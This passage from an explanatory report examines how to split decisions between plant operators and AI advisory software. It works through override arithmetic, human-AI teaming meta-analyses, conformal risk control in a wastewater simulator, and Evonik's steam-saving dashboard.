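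**The AI acts inside fixed bounds.** Managers might let the software set the blowers anywhere between 60 and 100 percent of capacity and move them by at most 5 points an hour, without anyone approving individual changes. The bounds limit the damage from any one mistake, but managers choose them for conditions they can foresee. A storm may require an immediate 20-point change, which would take the software four hours. The bounds can also permit useless settings. If a solvent has killed the bacteria, for example, the software can still raise the air to 100 percent. An alarm should therefore sound when the software stays at a bound for long, because the plant may have a problem that more air cannot solve.

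**The AI hands over to the operator when its stated uncertainty is too high.** It makes the routine changes itself, so the operator gets the hardest decisions at short notice, perhaps after hours with nothing to do. Forecast errors come in runs, so a storm may bring a whole morning of such decisions. If the model is wrong but its stated uncertainty is low, it does not hand over at all.

### When overrides help

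A short calculation shows when an operator's overrides improve on the software. Let p be the probability that a recommendation is right. The operator overrides a fraction h of the wrong recommendations and a fraction f of the right ones. After overriding a wrong recommendation, the operator makes the right decision with probability q. Overriding a right recommendation always produces a wrong decision. The share of right decisions is then

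p·(1 − f) + (1 − p)·h·q.

If the operator never intervenes, the share is p. Overrides therefore raise accuracy only if the right recommendations lost, p·f, are fewer than the wrong ones corrected, (1 − p)·h·q. Dividing both by p gives

f < ((1 − p)/p)·h·q.

With p = 0.95, h = 0.6 and q = 0.8, the limit on f is 2.5 percent. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 50 are wrong. The operator overrides 30 of these and corrects 24. Overriding 24 of the 950 right recommendations cancels this gain. An operator who overrides 10 percent of the right ones lowers accuracy from 95 to 87.9 percent, despite catching most of the software's errors.

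In the Berlin experiment with the simulated space capsule, overrides passed this test, because the students rejected almost none of the right diagnoses and more than half of the students rejected the one wrong diagnosis.

Experts can do worse. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a study in which wrong suggestions from a supposed AI lowered radiologists' accuracy on mammograms from roughly 80 percent to between 20 and 45 percent. The 20 and 45 percent figures correspond to h·q in the formula. If the AI were right 95 percent of the time, the radiologists could override only about 1 to 2.4 percent of its correct suggestions before their overrides did more harm than good.

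Better software can also make people less careful. The same paper cites an experiment in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read applications less carefully and performed worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. If p rises from 0.95 to 0.98 while h falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the limit on f drops from 2.5 to 0.5 percent. A utility therefore cannot assume that its measured value of h will still hold after a software update.

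### Directing attention to uncertain cases

Overrides can help much more where the software is often wrong. When p = 0.7 and h and q are unchanged, the limit on f is 21 percent. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 recommendations have p = 0.7 and the software marks them as uncertain. Of these, 70 are right, so 880 of the other 900 must be right for the total to be 950. The operator still overrides 60 percent of the wrong recommendations and 10 percent of the right ones.

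| What the operator reviews | Right decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 950 |
| Every recommendation | 879 |
| The 100 uncertain recommendations | 957 |
| 100 recommendations picked at random | 943 |

The same operator does harm by reviewing every case but some good by reviewing only the uncertain ones, which takes a tenth of the work. The last row shows that the operator's review also does harm if the stated uncertainty is uninformative.

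The calculation assumes that operators spot errors as well in uncertain cases as in others. They may not, because a faulty sensor or an unfamiliar load can mislead both the operator and the software. If h falls to 0.3 and q to 0.5 in the uncertain cases, the limit on f drops to 6.4 percent, and overriding 10 percent of the correct recommendations does harm again.

### When mistakes have unequal costs

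Accuracy counts every mistake equally. If overriding a wrong recommendation saves G on average and overriding a right one costs D, overrides reduce total cost when

f < ((1 − p)/p)·h·(G/D).

As in the earlier example, extra air costs 300 and prevents 80 percent of breaches, which cost 6,000 each. If the software recommends leaving the air alone and would be wrong in 5 percent of such hours, adding air in one of those hours saves 0.8 × 6,000 − 300, or 4,500 on average, while adding it in any other hour wastes 300. An operator who overrides the software in 60 percent of the hours when it is wrong (h = 0.6) therefore saves money on average as long as he or she overrides it in less than 47 percent of the hours when it is right (f < 0.47).

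The result is different when the software recommends more air and the operator withholds it. Suppose half of these recommendations are unnecessary because no breach would have occurred without the extra air. Withholding unnecessary air saves 300, but withholding necessary air costs 4,500. If the operator withholds 60 percent of the unnecessary air, f, the share of necessary air withheld, must stay below 4 percent for the operator's decisions to save money overall. The limit would be 60 percent if we only counted mistakes and ignored their costs.

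The utility could therefore let either the operator or the software increase the air supply alone, within the capacity of the blowers, but require both to agree before reducing it. This uses some extra electricity, but it makes supplying too much air an easier mistake to make than supplying too little, which is more serious. A single rule such as "the human always decides" doesn't account for this difference.

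### Are people with AI better than either alone?

Experiments on people working with AI can test how overrides turn out. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread between participants.

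People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

One set of experiments illustrates the pattern with three tasks that had the same design and the same AI accuracy:

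| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The third task used satellite images. Because p was 0.73 in both rows, the difference between 69 and 90 percent came from how people used the advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

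This result is awkward for plants, whose owners usually buy learned software because they expect it to do better than their operators. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. This is consistent with the calculation about uncertain cases, because people who see a confidence figure can still override any recommendation. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Their average effect was positive, at 0.22, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87.

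*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) argues that these experiments gave people too little chance to learn. The researchers re-examined all 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. A typical study had one session, 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on whether an answer was right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback. Their results were somewhat better, but the evidence for a difference was weak.

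People who got explanations from the AI but no feedback did worse than the better of the two by 0.31. Those who got both did better by 0.30, although the uncertainty range included zero. No study varied feedback within a single experiment, so other differences between the studies may explain this result. Feedback at a wastewater plant is also slower and less clear than in a laboratory.

Newer AI has not reversed the main finding. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers by October 2026. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. Combinations that divided the work did better, but this comparison was exploratory and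 cannot establish the cause. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process. They also excluded simple predictive models, which would rule out many of the forecasting models that plants use.

These findings do not justify removing the operator whenever the software scores higher. Where the law or safety requires a person, a person working with AI should be compared with a person working alone, and the combination performed better in both meta-analyses. The experiments also measured performance on set tasks, not whether somebody would notice that a factory had released a solvent.

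### Setting a limit on wrong approvals

Software that abstains needs a rule for when to do so. Conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2022, extends conformal prediction from intervals that miss the true value to other kinds of loss. Engineers adjust how cautious the software is until the loss on past cases is low enough.

At the invented plant, the software could approve a plan only if forecast ammonium stays below the limit by some margin. The loss is 1 if it approves a plan that leads to a breach, and 0 otherwise. The engineers test 99 past plans and use the smallest margin for which

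(total loss on the n past cases + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where B is the largest possible loss on one case and α is the average loss they will accept. Here B is 1. If α is 5 percent, at most 4 of the 99 plans may be wrong approvals, because (4 + 1)/100 = 0.05. Suppose a margin of 0.3 mg/L gives nine wrong approvals, 0.5 gives six and 0.6 gives four. The engineers choose 0.6.

Adding B treats the new case as if it had the worst possible outcome, which accounts for the small sample. If the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, and a larger margin never increases the loss, the average loss will be at most 5 percent. The loss could also measure the size of a breach, so that larger breaches count more.

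The 5 percent refers to all the plans people propose. If the software approves only 20 of every 100 plans and 5 of those approvals are wrong, a quarter of the approved plans would lead to a breach. An operator who sees "approved, 5% risk" would probably think the approved plan has only a 5 percent chance of leading to a breach.

### A wastewater simulator that gives counterexamples

Simethy and colleagues built their screening software for wastewater plants around the idea of conformal risk control. An operator proposes a plan for aeration or chemical dosing, and the software gives one of four responses:

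- It accepts the plan.
- It abstains because the plan is too unfamiliar or the simulations of it are inconsistent.
- It reopens a plan that it would have refused as unfamiliar, because its simulations agree well enough.
- It refuses a plan that at first looked safe and shows a counterexample, a simulation of the same plan in which the limit is crossed.

To find a counterexample, the software simulates the plan in one run and then again in segments, cutting it at the largest changes in the settings or the inflow. A perfectly consistent simulator would give the same result each time. In one plan with little oxygen, nitrous oxide peaked at 0.0426 in the single run, below the limit of 0.0465. When the software cut the run at a change in aeration, the peak rose to 0.0549. A detailed process simulator, which stood in for a real plant, gave 0.0599, also above the limit, so the software was right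 to refuse the plan. The operator can see which change caused the disagreement and revise that part of the plan.

In a larger test on the same process simulator, this method stopped 93 of 187 approvals of unsafe plans (50 percent) and blocked 16 of 653 approvals of safe ones (2.5 percent). The override condition applies here too, with the check in the operator's role, and the share of right approvals blocked was well below the limit of 14 percent. Cutting each run once in the middle stopped only 20 unsafe plans.

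But the method still failed to stop half the unsafe plans, and it stopped none of 194 when the simulations ran 24 steps ahead instead of 16. The 187 cases also came from 16 training runs of the model, so many probably involved the same plans and are not independent evidence.

The check matters most when someone is trying to save energy. Of 27 low-oxygen plans, 17 were unsafe, and the learned simulator had classified 15 of those as safe. The safe plans typically saved 2.4 percent of the aeration energy, while the unsafe ones saved up to about 7 percent. An operator or optimiser seeking the largest saving would therefore tend to choose an unsafe plan.

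Simethy and colleagues also replayed records from two Danish plants, Avedøre and Agtrup. They scored each method by adding one point for every safe plan it refused and four for every unsafe plan it approved. Their scores and percentages correspond to these counts:

| Plant and method | Unsafe plans approved | Safe plans refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avedøre, refuse only unfamiliar plans | 17 of 64 | 0 | 68 |
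| Avedøre, also refuse inconsistent simulations | 3 of 64 | 27 | 39 |
| Avedøre, also reopen some plans | 3 of 64 | 27 | 39 |
| Agtrup, refuse only unfamiliar plans | 2 of 24 | 2 | 10 |
| Agtrup, also refuse inconsistent simulations | 0 of 24 | 7 | 7 |
| Agtrup, also reopen some plans | 0 of 24 | 5 | 5 |

At Avedøre, the consistency check prevented 14 unsafe approvals but refused 27 safe plans, so it was worthwhile only if an unsafe approval was at least about twice as bad as a needless refusal. Reopening made no difference at Avedøre and recovered two plans at Agtrup. The researchers report a 43.6 percent reduction in the combined score and attribute it to Agtrup, but by their figures Avedøre accounts for 29 points of the 34-point reduction.

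The software's 10 percent risk setting does not limit unsafe approvals to 10 percent. Its cut-offs are based on how unfamiliar past plans were and how much their simulations disagreed, whereas the margin in the invented example is set by counting wrong approvals. At Avedøre, refusing only unfamiliar plans still let unsafe ones through in 27 percent of cases. No operators took part in the tests, so it is unknown whether a counterexample would persuade an operator to change a plan.

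### Evonik's steam-saving dashboard

Evonik, a German chemical company, has software that advises operators on running a distillation column. The column separates 1-butene, a chemical raw material, from similar hydrocarbons, which takes a lot of steam. Engineers ran more than a million process simulations and trained models to reproduce the results almost instantly. A dashboard uses current plant data to recommend an efficient operating point, and the operator decides whether to follow the recommendation.

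Evonik's researchers described the method in *Chemical Engineering & Technology* on 14 October 2026. According to the trade magazine Chemical Processing, they reported that daily steam use fell by an average of 6 percent after the dashboard was introduced in late 2024, while the product stayed within specification. Evonik gives about the same figure for "specific" steam use, which normally means steam per tonne of product.

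If the column used 100 tonnes of steam a day to make 50 tonnes of product, cutting production to 47 tonnes could reduce daily steam use by 6 percent without any gain in efficiency. Steam use per tonne of product avoids that problem, but it can still change with the feedstock, the weather or the condition of the equipment.

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the dashboard's effect from the effects of anything else that changed at about the same time. Staff might have cleaned a heat exchanger, or high energy prices might have made everyone more careful with steam. If managers introduced the dashboard after an unusually wasteful period, consumption would probably have fallen anyway. Evonik explains that plants often use extra energy to keep a safety margin on product quality. Operators could have reduced that margin without any AI, just because somebody asked them to.

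The comparison also doesn't measure how much the operators contributed. Steam use may have fallen because they followed good advice or because they corrected bad advice. To find out, Evonik would have to compare the recommendations with what the operators did and with the results. The 6 percent saving is plausible, and the model's advice may well have produced much of it, but the figure is weak evidence for any particular division of authority.

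Evonik has started another advisory project, this one with the software company Imubit at a plant in Singapore. Evonik and Imubit (2026) say they will establish baselines and ways of measuring results during the pilot and decide on any further use afterwards. Agreeing on the measure in advance makes it harder to pick a flattering one later, but it does not replace a comparison group.

### Keeping the operator able to decide

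An operator who always sees the recommendation first may gradually stop forming an independent opinion. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested designs that make people think before relying on an AI, including one that asks for a decision before showing the advice. In their 2021 experiment, the designs reduced overreliance, but participants gave the lowest ratings to those that reduced it most. To limit the annoyance, the wastewater utility could hide the advice until the operator has entered a judgement in only one of every ten quiet hours, chosen at random.

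Practice should include ordinary hours. If the software hands over only difficult hours, operators lose their sense of how the plant normally responds and have nothing to compare an upset with. Trainers can show operators data from a recorded day up to 10:00, ask them to estimate the chance of a breach at 13:00 given the air supply actually used, and then reveal the actual reading. Recorded data cannot show what a different air supply would have done, so practice in choosing settings still needs a simulator.

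For each override, the utility should record the recommendation, its stated uncertainty, the operator's decision, the reason and the result. Operators can choose the reason from a short list, with options such as a suspect sensor, news from a factory or maintenance work. If most successful overrides involve the same sensor, the utility should repair it. If they involve news from factories, the software needs a way to receive that news.

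Keeping the log can also change how operators behave. If approval takes one click and an override requires a written paragraph, a tired operator will approve. Asking operators to explain a random sample of their approvals would make the effort more equal. Managers should not use the log to punish every override that turns out badly, because operators would soon learn that following wrong advice is safer for them than rejecting it.

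Operators can use some overrides to test the AI's warnings. Herrmann describes an operator who ignores a warning that a pump will fail, but keeps a spare ready to see whether the warning was right. The operator could also raise the alarm threshold temporarily and check whether the new threshold would still have caught earlier failures. This works when a failed pump is cheap and easy to replace. It would be irresponsible to test a warning of toxic gas this way.

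To compare operators with the software, managers have to score both on the same cases. In the calculation with 100 uncertain recommendations, the operator's review raises the number of right decisions from 70 to about 77. On the other 900, the software alone is right 98 percent of the time. A manager who compared 77 percent with 98 percent would conclude that the operator was weaker, even though the operator improved the results on the harder cases.

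The operators need to see these scores too. Because many results arrive after a shift ends, the utility could send each operator a weekly list of their own estimates, the software's estimates and the actual readings. In three studies with detailed enough data, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to follow a better-performing AI over time only when they had informative signals about when to trust it.
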